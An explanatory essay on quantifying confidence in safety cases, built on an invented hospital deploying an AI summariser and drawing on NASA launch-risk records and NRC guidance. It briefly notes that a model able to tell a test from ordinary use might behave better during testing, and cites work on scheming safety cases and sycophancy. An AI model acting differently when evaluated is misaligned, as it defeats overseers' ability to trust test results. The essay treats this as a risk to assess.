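Suppose the hospital replaces its ratings with numbers. All the figures below are invented. Before the hospital acts on any of its decisions, experts estimate the chance that each entry's claim is false, and how many extra serious harms per 100,000 summaries would follow if it were. For D4, the claim is that the list includes every seriously harmful way of misleading a doctor.

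| Entry | Chance that the claim is false | Added serious harms per 100,000 summaries if it is | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 20% | 2 | 0.4 |
| D2 | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| D3 | 10% | 3 | 0.3 |
| **D1 to D3** | | | **1.0** |
| D4, low estimate | 5% | 2 | 0.1 |
| D4, high estimate | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| **All four entries** | | | **1.1 to 21** |

An expert could defend either estimate for D4. The optimist can argue that doctors have read colleagues' summaries for generations and know the usual mistakes. The pessimist can point out that the two English hospital teams both left missed doses off their lists of antibiotic failures, and that a failure the graders cannot see might affect a large share of summaries.

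The total therefore depends mainly on the estimate for D4, which accounts for about a tenth of the risk on the low estimate and 95% on the high one. If the hospital halved the risk from D1, D2 and D3, it would remove 0.5 harms from a total that might be 21. Reporting the midpoint, about 11, would not help, because nobody has better evidence for it than for the low or high estimate.

A wide range of estimates can still settle a decision if the whole range is above or below the limit the board will tolerate. A board willing to tolerate 30 serious harms per 100,000 summaries could go ahead on either estimate, and one that would tolerate only 0.5 should refuse on either. For any limit between 1.1 and 21, the decision depends on D4. Records of how much harm in other technologies came from unlisted failure modes might narrow the range.

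### Methods that put numbers on confidence

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed more formal methods for such calculations. An analyst enters a level of trust for each piece of evidence and a strength for each link in the argument, and software calculates confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of these methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which pass probabilities from one claim to the next. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, which keeps uncertainty about a claim separate from disbelief in it. The last used weighted averages.

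Most proponents had supported their method with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then altered them while keeping the original weights and rules. Nine of the 12 methods then gave implausible results. The other three were not tested this way, because they had no worked example to reproduce for two of them and the third's example was not suited to a fair alteration.

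In six methods, good evidence about some hazards hid bad evidence about another. One altered example had 21 hazards and scored 0.801 out of 1 for the sufficiency of its top claim. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence for one hazard strongly unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.765, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. An engineer who saw that evidence would want to investigate the hazard first.

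Three methods gave different results depending on how people counted the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, the score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system and the evidence had not changed. The hospital would have the same problem, because it could count "the summary omits a fact" as one failure mode or divide it into dozens.

Graydon and Holloway also tested a method that includes a figure for confidence that the hazard analysis is complete. When they lowered this figure from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Someone who completely distrusts a list of hazards has no reason to be 86% confident in a safety claim that rests on it. A hospital that used this method could completely revise its assessment of D4 with little effect on the result.

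Estimating likelihood and severity separately can hide large differences in risk. In another example, Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same set of failure frequencies and the same set of severities. In one, the most frequent failure was the mildest, and in the other it was the most severe. The second system carried at least a hundred thousand times as much risk, yet the method could not distinguish them. The hospital would make the same mistake if it gave D4 one typical likelihood and one typical severity to cover many different missing failures.

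The evidence for the methods was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed sample arguments. The method's results differed from the students' answers about as much as each student's answers differed when they repeated an assessment. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the other eight were neutral, but their opinions do not measure its accuracy.

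Graydon and Holloway conclude that the methods need further validation, and that until then nobody has a plausible justification for relying on them to decide which critical systems to deploy. They do not claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong. A method that fails in odd cases might still do better on average than unaided judgement, but finding out would take controlled experiments or historical studies, such as a study of whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents.

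Researchers are still developing ways to quantify confidence in assurance arguments. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) presents a method that requires whoever writes the argument to state and justify the validity of each inference, and that carries belief, disbelief and uncertainty through the whole argument. This makes it harder to hide a weak step. But the paper illustrates the method with a simple example, the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found insufficient.

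Even a sound method would need very good inputs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied two simple calculations to part of an argument that an AI model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. This part had only seven components, but reaching 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A full case would require even higher confidence in each component, unless some claims had several independent lines of support. The paper also used language models to simulate a panel of experts, so that others could reproduce the estimates. But an estimate can be reproducible without being accurate, since, as Graydon and Holloway remark, a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

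### Rough numbers for comparing doubts

Numbers may be more useful for comparing doubts than for measuring safety. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby first ask whether the argument is sound when the residual doubts are set aside. Experts then judge the risk of each residual doubt, meaning its likelihood multiplied by its consequences, and put it in one of three categories:

- A *significant* doubt exceeds the threshold for concern on its own, so the authors must remove or reduce it.
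- A *minor* doubt falls below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. Of such doubts, Bloomfield and Rushby write that "10 might be acceptable, but not 100".
- A *negligible* doubt stays below the threshold even in large numbers.

One example of a minor doubt is whether a reviewer has dismissed a real alarm from a program that checks code for faults. Many of these alarms are false, so a person has to review them. Each bug missed this way may cause trouble very rarely, but a hundred of them together could cause it often.

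This scheme avoids the masking problem, because one significant doubt blocks the case however good the rest is. It is also easier for the experts, who only need to decide whether a risk is well below a threshold. But D4 could still belong in any of the three categories, depending on which expert the hospital asks. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the numbers, and use them mainly to see where an argument is weak. They also derive an upper limit on the probability that the top claim is false, by adding up the probabilities of the residual doubts. The limit holds only if the list of doubts is complete. The list can include a vague doubt such as "something missing here", but then somebody has to give it a probability.

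*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that Google DeepMind did not analyse how critical each claim was or how much confidence each claim needed. It recommends that reviewers ask a developer for an assessment of confidence, or at least for the parts of the case it considers weakest. Ideally, reviewers form their own view of the weakest parts before they see the developer's answer. The hospital could name D4 as its weakest point without estimating a probability.

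Another comparative use of numbers is sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes one input and sees how much the conclusion changes. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, treat confidence figures as starting points to vary, and compare ratios rather than absolute values. They took up the subject after someone discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, when the safety case had already been issued. The discovery cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment. Those tests appeared in many branches of the argument, and an ordinary argument tree does not show such links between branches.

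Hobbs and colleagues recorded the people and equipment behind each piece of evidence in an example case for a train control system. Their program detected that one approver had signed off a 29-page report within three hours, which seemed too quick for a full review, and reduced confidence in everything that person had approved. Confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68%, because the same person had approved almost all the verification reports. The decimals mean little, but the company has good reason to check that person's work.

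### Gaps with a common cause

The hospital's subtotal of 1.0 has a similar weakness, because it is calculated as if each gap affected risk separately. Suppose the two hospitals that supplied the test notes also supplied the graders, and both always record allergies in a special box. The notes would then be unusually easy to summarise, which affects D1, and the graders would have learned to look for allergies only in that box, which affects D3.

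On the invented figures, D1 and D3 add up to 0.7 expected harms. But the experts estimated each harm on the assumption that only that claim was false. If both are false, the model omits allergies from other hospitals' notes and the graders who should catch this do not, so the harm might be 12 per 100,000 rather than 2 + 3 = 5. If the two claims fail independently, both are false 2% of the time and the total is

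18% × 2 + 8% × 3 + 2% × 12 = 0.84.

If the common cause means that D1's claim is false whenever D3's is, both are false 10% of the time, D1's alone is false another 10%, and the total becomes

10% × 2 + 10% × 12 = 1.4,

which is twice the simple sum. Had the harms merely added up to 5, the average would have stayed at 0.7, because averages add even when causes are linked. The chance of having both problems at once would still have risen from 2% to 10%.

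Addition can also overstate the risk when two entries count the same harm. If a summary misleads a doctor in a way that is missing from the list, and the graders also overlooked it, the hospital might count the resulting injury under both D3 and D4. Adding probabilities does give an upper limit. The chance that at least one of the claims behind D1, D2 and D3 is false cannot exceed 20% + 30% + 10% = 60%, however the claims are linked. Adding the harm from each entry does not guarantee an upper limit on the total harm.

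### What practitioners use

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. All of them relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters, nine had used checklists, and only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system.

Thirteen of the 19 interviewees had a negative opinion of quantitative methods. Some doubted that experts can turn their knowledge of a process into a reliable number. One wondered how to defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator, and some held that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". But most of the critics had never used such a method on a real system. Of the two people who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so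 the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

Thirteen interviewees named extra work as an obstacle to assessing confidence by any method, but quantitative methods may take only a moderate amount of work. Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* that three of these methods would take between 13 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 elements, and would require between 390 and 735 separate judgements. Their model assumes five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each judgement about a step in the argument. If these estimates are roughly right, the work is feasible for an organisation, and the main objection to the methods is that nobody knows whether their results can be trusted.

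### Limiting the total risk without a list

The hospital could also measure the total risk instead of estimating the effect of each gap. It would run the model on a large number of real notes and count the seriously misleading summaries, whatever their cause. If there are none, the result puts an upper limit on the combined rate of all failure modes, including those nobody has described.

Let *p* be the chance that a summary is seriously misleading. The chance of seeing no such summary in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. With 300,000 clean summaries, the limit is about 1 in 100,000.

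*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the 95% means software with a failure rate above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the rate is below the limit with 95% probability. To claim that, an assessor also needs a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test.

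Such a trial would address the problem of D4 well. On the pessimist's figures, a missing failure mode might cause 40 serious harms per 100,000 summaries, so the hospital would expect about 120 in the trial. The chance of seeing none would be practically zero. A trial with no serious harms would therefore rule out the pessimist's figure, even if nobody had suggested what the failure might be.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

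Few assessors can justify a complete prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the beliefs they can defend, and finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the worst prediction. If that prediction is acceptable, the assessors do not need to specify the rest of the prior.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the method to explain how aircraft can be as safe as they are when nobody could test them for long enough. Let *c* be the confidence that a system has no fault that could cause a critical failure, and *q* the chance that a faulty system fails on any one occasion. The chance of surviving *n* occasions is

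*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink as *n* grows, so 90% confidence that there are no such faults gives at least a 90% chance of never having a critical failure. For the second term, the method uses the most damaging value of *q* given experience so far. A high value is unlikely because the system would probably have failed already, and a very low value would do little harm in future. Test flights can therefore support a prediction for a small fleet over its first six months, and experience from those months can support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six.

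This requires an initial confidence of about 90%, which has to come from the safety case. The hospital's argument is therefore partly circular, because its safety case depends on the list that D4 calls into question. It is also hard to believe that a general-purpose model will never produce a seriously misleading summary. The hospital would do better to start from beliefs about the failure rate, for example that it is probably below some value.

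Assuming the worst about what is unknown can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many tests software must pass without a failure before an assessor can claim a 99% chance that it will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the assessor needs 4,602 tests. They then keep only what that prior implies about three broad ranges of failure rate and assume the worst about everything else. The requirement rises to between roughly 39,000 and 47,000 tests, depending on where they draw the ranges.

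A failure during the test raises the requirement further, and under some sets of beliefs no number of later successes would be enough. Salako and Muhammad also stress that the method is conservative only for a particular question and set of beliefs. The prior that gives the worst answer to one question may not give the worst answer to another.

### What can break the limit

The limit applies only if the trial resembles later use. A trial without failures on notes from two hospitals gives no limit on the failure rate at a third, which is the concern in D1. Use can also change while the notes stay the same. If doctors come to trust the summaries and stop opening the originals, the same errors will hurt more patients. Reliability engineers describe use with an *operational profile*, the mix of tasks that people give a system and how often each occurs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach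 to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) bases its assessment on such a profile, and notes that language models are evaluated largely on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions.

The supplier may also replace the model before the hospital has collected 300,000 summaries, which would take 300 days at 1,000 a day. The hospital would then have to start again or argue that the new version is no worse than the old one, which requires evidence of its own.

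The trials are also unlikely to be independent. The hospital learns less from a thousand summaries for patients with the same condition, written from notes in the same format, than from a thousand unrelated ones. According to Salako and Muhammad, even small departures from independence can significantly affect conservative estimates.

The limit also covers only failures that graders recognise. If they catch half of the seriously misleading summaries, 300,000 apparently clean ones support a limit of 2 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. If they catch a tenth, the limit is 1 in 10,000. If they catch none of a certain kind, as with the nurses' observations, the trial puts no limit on that kind. The hospital can run the trial without a list of failure modes, but graders are most likely to miss failures that nobody has told them to look for. The hospital could instead count harm to patients,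 which requires no theory of how summaries mislead, but harm may appear months later and staff may attribute it to something else.

A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave better in the test. More trials of the same kind would not correct this, because they would all have the same bias. The hospital could instead grade a random sample of summaries after doctors have used them, so that nothing in the notes would indicate a test. The sample would still miss behaviour that appears only in circumstances that did not arise during the sampling period.

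Finally, some failure rates are too low to test. At five minutes each, grading 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work. Aviation regulators look for a rate of catastrophic failure no higher than one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. More harmful failures have to be rarer, so trials are least able to support a safety claim where failures would be worst.

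## How much risk has lain outside the list in other technologies?

The estimate for D4 dominated the hospital's total because nobody had evidence of how much harm comes from failures that are missing from a list. Spaceflight and nuclear power provide some evidence. Engineers in both fields use *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which they list the chains of events that could end in an accident, estimate the probability of each, and add up the results. Decades later, others can compare the total with the accidents that happened.

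The main comparison of this kind is *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2016), a NASA-funded study. It examines how far the actual risk of a new system exceeds the calculated risk, and attributes the difference to unknown and underappreciated failure modes. An earlier paper from the NASA group, *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014), uses "underappreciated" only for risks that people underestimate because they lack knowledge of the causes, not for those they simply have not analysed in detail.

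Here, the *listed risk* is the calculated total, and the *missing risk* is the rest of the risk. A failure mode on the list still contributes to the missing risk if its rating is too low.

### The Space Shuttle

Nobody can observe the risk of a single flight, so the Shuttle figures are reconstructions. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin and colleagues (2011) used the latest Shuttle risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been.

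Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a careful analyst would have calculated before the two fatal accidents. In 1986, hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets and ruptured the fuel tank. In 2003, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam from the tank had punctured a wing during launch. Benjamin's team kept the model but replaced the hindsight probabilities for these two kinds of failure with the much lower ones that engineers assigned after the repairs. For the first flight, the full model gives an actual risk of losing the crew of about 1 in 12, and the altered model gives a listed risk of about 1 in 42. Just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the actual risk was about five times the listed risk, and before the 87th it was about three times.

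The factor of five is not the error of any analysis done at the time. In 1982, one consultancy used engineering judgement to estimate the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another consultancy relied more on failure data and estimated it at about 1 in 35. According to a press report reposted on collectSPACE, a site for space enthusiasts, managers in those years believed the chance was 1 in 100,000, while engineers believed it was closer to 1 in 100. The hindsight estimate for the flights leading up to Challenger is about 1 in 10, so the data-based estimate was too low by a factor of three or four and the managers' figure by a factor of 10,000.

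The reconstruction may also understate the missing risk. It credits the imaginary analyst with all but two of the programme's lessons, more than a real analyst in 1985 would have had. Both versions of the model may also omit a serious fault that never appeared in 135 flights. But the reconstruction could instead overstate the missing risk, because it assumes that nobody would have rated the seals and the foam as more dangerous than they seemed after the repairs. An analyst who was worried about the seals would have estimated the risk more accurately.

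### Rockets and reactors

Rockets fail often enough for people to count the failures. Benjamin and colleagues collected the records of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Those with at least five launches failed in 21 of their 75 earliest launches, or 28%. Over all 3,665 launches of the 19 systems, the failure rate was about 7%.

Missing risk accounts for only part of this difference, because engineers also reduced the risks they already knew about. The paper separates the two by comparing the steep fall in failures during the early flights with the slow decline that followed, and treats the slow decline as the change in listed risk over time. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, the curve for all risks starts at 72% and the curve for listed risks at about 7%, a ratio of ten. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas and about one for Delta. Delta's designers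 had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

These ratios are less reliable than the counts behind them. Most of the rockets had no probabilistic risk assessment, so the listed risk is an inference from the failures. Other analysts using the same launch data obtained significantly different early failure rates, some higher and some lower.

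The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full-scale modern assessment of reactor risk, put the chance of a core-melt accident at an American reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, four times the prediction. The first two accidents came within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000, so one estimate is that the actual risk at the time of the prediction was between 4 and 10 times the predicted risk. The upper figure is probably too high, since a count that stops soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate.

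Three accidents is a small sample. If the prediction had been exactly right, the expected number by 2012 would have been about 0.75, and the chance of three or more about 4%, so bad luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. Fukushima counts as one accident here because it had one initiating event. Counting its three core melts separately would make the rate 5 in 15,080, or about 1 in 3,000. The prediction was also for American reactors, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet design.

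Benjamin and colleagues conclude from all their data that a new system's missing risk ranges from about equal to its listed risk to ten times as large, and is typically four times as large for complex systems with little or no operating experience.

### A margin for the missing risk

Engineers on large projects routinely hold a reserve for cost, time and weight because they expect to have forgotten something. When the study appeared, official policy for spacecraft and reactors did not require a similar reserve for the calculated probability of an accident. The study argues that omitting this reserve amounts to assuming that the risk missing from the calculation is small.

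Their remedy is to set the limit on the listed risk lower than the limit on the total risk. The *margin ratio* is the missing risk divided by the listed risk, so the total is the listed risk multiplied by one plus the ratio. Hence

highest acceptable listed risk = limit on total risk ÷ (1 + margin ratio).

Suppose NASA will tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew, and the margin ratio is 4. The listed risk can then be at most 1 in 500, because the missing risk would be four times that, or 4 in 500, and the two add up to 1 in 100.

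The ratio depends on how new the technology is, how much time pressure the project is under, and how its managers behave. The table simplifies the authors' descriptions.

| Margin ratio | Kind of system | Record behind it | Highest listed risk for a total of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights | 1 in 100 |
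| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | Delta | 1 in 200 |
| About 2 | New technology, with either moderate time pressure or heavy pressure offset by good management | Atlas; the Shuttle, had later improvements been in place | 1 in 300 |
| About 4 | New technology, heavy time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | Shuttle | 1 in 500 |
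| Up to 9 | Technology far beyond the designers' experience, extreme time pressure, safety a low priority | Molniya/Soyuz | 1 in 1,000 |

The authors offer these ratios as rough guidelines, which is all the evidence supports. Most of it comes from four launch programmes, and the authors already knew how the rockets had performed when they described the conditions in each row. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether time pressure, new technology or hierarchical management caused the extra risk.

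Using a ratio also assumes that the missing risk shrinks along with the listed risk. The paper's reason is that repairs after an accident usually protect against more than that accident. After Columbia, for example, crews photographed the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs also revealed micrometeoroid damage. The paper concedes that a narrow repair would not have this effect. In the worked example, a repair that halved the listed risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 but left the missing risk unchanged would lower the total only from 10 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000. Someone who still applied a ratio of 4 would report 5 in 1,000.

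The zero in the first row is also open to doubt, because it assumes that operation gradually exposes the missing risk and that engineers then remove it. In the launch data, the chance of failure halved about every 40 flights while this went on. But Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) point out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* that any modification can introduce new failure modes, and that some missing risk may be inherent in the system. For example, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the Shuttle tank's foam, to comply with a directive from the workplace safety regulator. More debris then struck the orbiter, which raised the chance of losing the crew by about 80%, according to the hindsight model.

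In NASA's version of the method, Dezfuli and colleagues also divide the argument that a system is safe enough between two parties. The supplier argues that the listed risk is within its reduced limit. The organisation that set the limit argues that the reduction is large enough to cover the risk missing from the list, so a supplier cannot pass by assuming a small margin.

### Whether an AI model qualifies

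A general-purpose model seems to belong in one of the lower rows of the table, since the technology is new and its developers are in a hurry. But multiplying its calculated risk by five or ten does not deal with D4 unless the analysis meets two conditions set by Benjamin and colleagues. The listed risk must be consistent with results from similar systems that have both substantial operating experience and a full-scale risk assessment, and the analysis must not knowingly leave out sources of risk that could be important.

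No general-purpose model appears to meet this condition. Its developer would need an older, similar model for which somebody had listed the failure modes across all its main uses, calculated the risk, and compared the result with years of recorded harm. Developers have plenty of experience of people using their models, but none appears to have published such an assessment. The step from one model to the next is also not much like the step from Thor to Delta, because Delta's engineers could identify and replace an unreliable part, while developers can seldom trace a model's bad behaviour to one component.

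The hospital does not qualify either. The rocket record is no evidence for multiplying its subtotal of 1.0 by five, even though the resulting 5 looks plausible. The rule about 125 uses is even less suitable, because a model that writes 1,000 summaries a day passes that number in a morning. Rockets became safer with use because explosions were impossible to overlook and engineers looked for the cause before flying many more, whereas a misleading summary may go unnoticed, so that nobody learns from it.

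The record does support the weaker conclusion that a developer who treats an AI model's unlisted risk as negligible needs an argument for doing so. Spacecraft and reactors obey well-understood physics, and their engineers had strong reasons to make good lists, yet the unlisted risk was often at least as large as the listed risk.

### Noticed but underrated

Benjamin and colleagues class the causes of both Shuttle accidents as underrated rather than unknown. Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that the seals could fail at low temperatures, and before the Columbia accident that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues blame the underestimates largely on confidence from earlier successes and on poor checking of the models. For example, nobody had adequately tested the model of foam damage to the wing's edge over the full range of flight conditions. Youngblood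 and Dezfuli add that anomalies involving the same mechanisms had already occurred on earlier flights, and that NASA's procedures failed to reveal how dangerous they were.

An engineer could have entered both hazards in a register years before the accidents, which counts against the claim that people cannot list the gaps that matter. But the same history supports the claim that they cannot judge how much each gap matters, and an entry rated "low" might have made the seals look like a settled question. In the hospital, the equivalent mistake would be in D1, D2 or D3 rather than in D4. Everyone knows that the test notes come from only two hospitals, but they may all underestimate how much that matters.

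The Shuttle may be a poor guide to how often missing risk is of this type. According to the paper, few unknown failure modes were probably left by the first flight, because much of the technology was mature and engineers had tested the new features extensively. In a more novel system, a larger share of the failure modes could be unknown.

The reactor accidents fit neither description neatly. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor that the Reactor Safety Study left out of its estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a type that risk analyses of the time did not cover, although people knew that operators could do the wrong thing. The paper counts Fukushima as a known risk, which leaves a rate of 1 in 15,000 for known risks, close to the prediction. It acknowledges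 that others would call the Fukushima risk underrated, and that a single accident cannot settle the matter.

The answer can also depend on how far back an investigator traces the causes. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed more than 50 failures and other serious incidents, most of them involving rockets and spacecraft. They found that human errors were far more common as root causes than faulty hardware, although risk analyses tend to concentrate on hardware. In 1999, for instance, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had typed a wrong number into the flight software. The staff who checked the software did not understand it well enough to notice, the tests used default values instead of the real ones, and people at the launch site saw something odd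 but did not pursue it. A typing error is a known failure mode, but the chance that it would get past every check was underrated, and the particular combination of lapses may have been unknown. Careful investigators could classify the accident in any of these three ways, so any split between unknown and underrated risk is partly a matter of judgement.

### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear regulation

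The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) often has to use an incomplete risk assessment to decide whether a plant may change its design or operation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how it does this. Besides uncertainty about the numbers in an assessment and about how it models events, the guidance identifies *completeness uncertainty*, which comes from sources of risk that the assessment does not include.

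Some of these omissions are deliberate. A plant's risk assessment may not cover earthquakes, or accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. Its analysts may have lacked the resources to model fires started by an earthquake. There is no agreed method for assessing other factors, such as ageing and the behaviour of organisations. Leaving out organisational behaviour is a problem because management is one of the factors that the NASA study links to a large missing risk.

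An operator with a known omission can extend the assessment, change its request so that the omission no longer matters, or try to show that the omitted risk is negligible. One way to show this is a *bounding analysis*, which assumes the worst credible outcome and a correspondingly pessimistic likelihood. If the result hardly changes even then, the operator may leave the item out. NRC staff check the reasoning and may reject the application if the reasoning is inadequate.

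The hospital could apply the same procedure to D2. Suppose 1 note in 10,000 is in another language, and the hospital assumes that every summary of such a note leads to serious harm. That would add 10 harms per 100,000 summaries, which is too many to dismiss, so the hospital should either test those notes or keep its restriction to English. Nobody needs to know how the model fails on those notes to do a bounding analysis, but someone must have noticed that the notes exist and know roughly how many there are.

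No such calculation is possible for failure modes that nobody has recognised. Drouin and colleagues state that these "cannot be addressed analytically", by probabilities or by any other form of analysis. The NRC relies instead on three of its general principles:

- *Defence in depth* means several layers of protection, so that a surprise in one layer does not by itself cause a disaster.
- *Safety margins* mean that equipment can withstand more than the calculations say it will have to.
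- *Performance monitoring* means watching the plant after a change, to catch effects that nobody predicted.

The safety margins here are physical, such as a thicker pipe, not a reserve of probability like NASA's. But part of the NRC's review has a similar effect. Staff look least closely at applications whose calculated risk is about a tenth of the guideline or less, and more closely as the risk approaches the guideline. That tenfold gap happens to equal the largest allowance in the NASA table, although the NRC does not present it as an allowance for unknown failure modes.

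The NRC therefore does not require a complete list. It requires operators to deal with each omission they know about, and it looks beyond the list for protection against the rest. This works best where the layers of protection do not depend on knowing what will go wrong. A reactor's containment building holds back radioactive material regardless of what melted the core, as long as the building survives. In the hospital, a doctor who always opened the original notes would provide some of the same protection.

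The approach also relies on decades of experience with one family of reactors. Drouin and colleagues warn that the lists of uncertainties they use, and some of their numerical criteria for leaving items out, may not suit new designs. The NRC's guide to risk assessments for reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water is *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026). The NRC was still issuing it for trial use in August 2026, more than four years after the first trial version.

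## Do unknown failure modes dominate the risk of general-purpose AI models?

Unknown failure modes dominate a model's risk if more than half of its expected harm comes from failures that nobody responsible for the model has described. The NASA ratios do not test whether this is the case, because the missing risk in them also includes failure modes that engineers had described but rated too low. If most of the risk comes from unknown failures, D4 outweighs the rest of the hospital's register, but if most of it comes from underrated ones, the hospital may already have the right entries and need better evidence about them.

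### Why a list might miss most of the risk

Engineers usually find failure modes by comparing what a system should do with what it might do instead, so they need a specification. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that AI systems often lack one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training. Developers give a model a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and a huge amount of data, and nobody writes down how it should behave in every situation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) finds that people still struggle to specify desired behaviour precisely enough for models to follow it reliably across real-world uses. The hospital can require a summary to include every allergy, but it would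 struggle to specify how much emphasis a nurse's observation deserves, and without that specification a guide-word team has no standard to compare the model's emphasis with.

Open-ended use makes hazards harder to identify, because they depend on the setting. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides traditional safety engineering into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, identify hazards, set safety requirements, and check that these cover all the hazards. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know where people will use it, so these steps fall to the organisations that deploy it, such as hospitals. The American aviation regulator certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane.

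Aviation's record suggests that this gap is serious. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They attribute all the modern failures to the fifth step, sometimes together with earlier ones. A model's developer cannot complete these steps. But their main example, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, involved a known failure mode. The designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the airflow, and engineers have always known that sensors fail.

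Developers also cannot derive a model's failures from its design because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. According to Lee and colleagues, developers discover a model's abilities after training, and these abilities can change with further training or different prompts. A hospital that uses another company's model may not even control when a new version arrives. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

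*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) concludes that opacity, open-ended use and a large range of possible actions make it hard to claim that any safety analysis of a general-purpose model is complete. It calls this uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. Its template is for arguing that a model cannot give attackers dangerous help with cyberattacks, and it divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Like the pump's commanded and uncommanded infusions, these categories cover every case by definition, but testers cannot tell from the word "novel" what to look for. For novel attacks, the paper therefore proposes monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a way to take the model offline quickly. It acknowledges that harm may spread faster than anyone can respond and that developers have strong incentives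 not to withdraw a product.

For conventional attacks, they propose testing the easiest scenarios. If the model cannot help with those, it probably cannot help with harder ones either, including some that nobody has listed. An incomplete list is then less of a problem, but this argument no longer applies once a model can help with the easiest scenarios.

All this makes it very likely that any list of a general-purpose model's failure modes is incomplete, but it does not establish that the missing failures cause most of the harm. A list could omit many minor failures, such as misaligned tables, and still include the few that injure patients. The same difficulties affect listed failures. For example, engineers who cannot trace behaviour to a design cannot calculate how often a known failure will occur, and a new release may make it more frequent.

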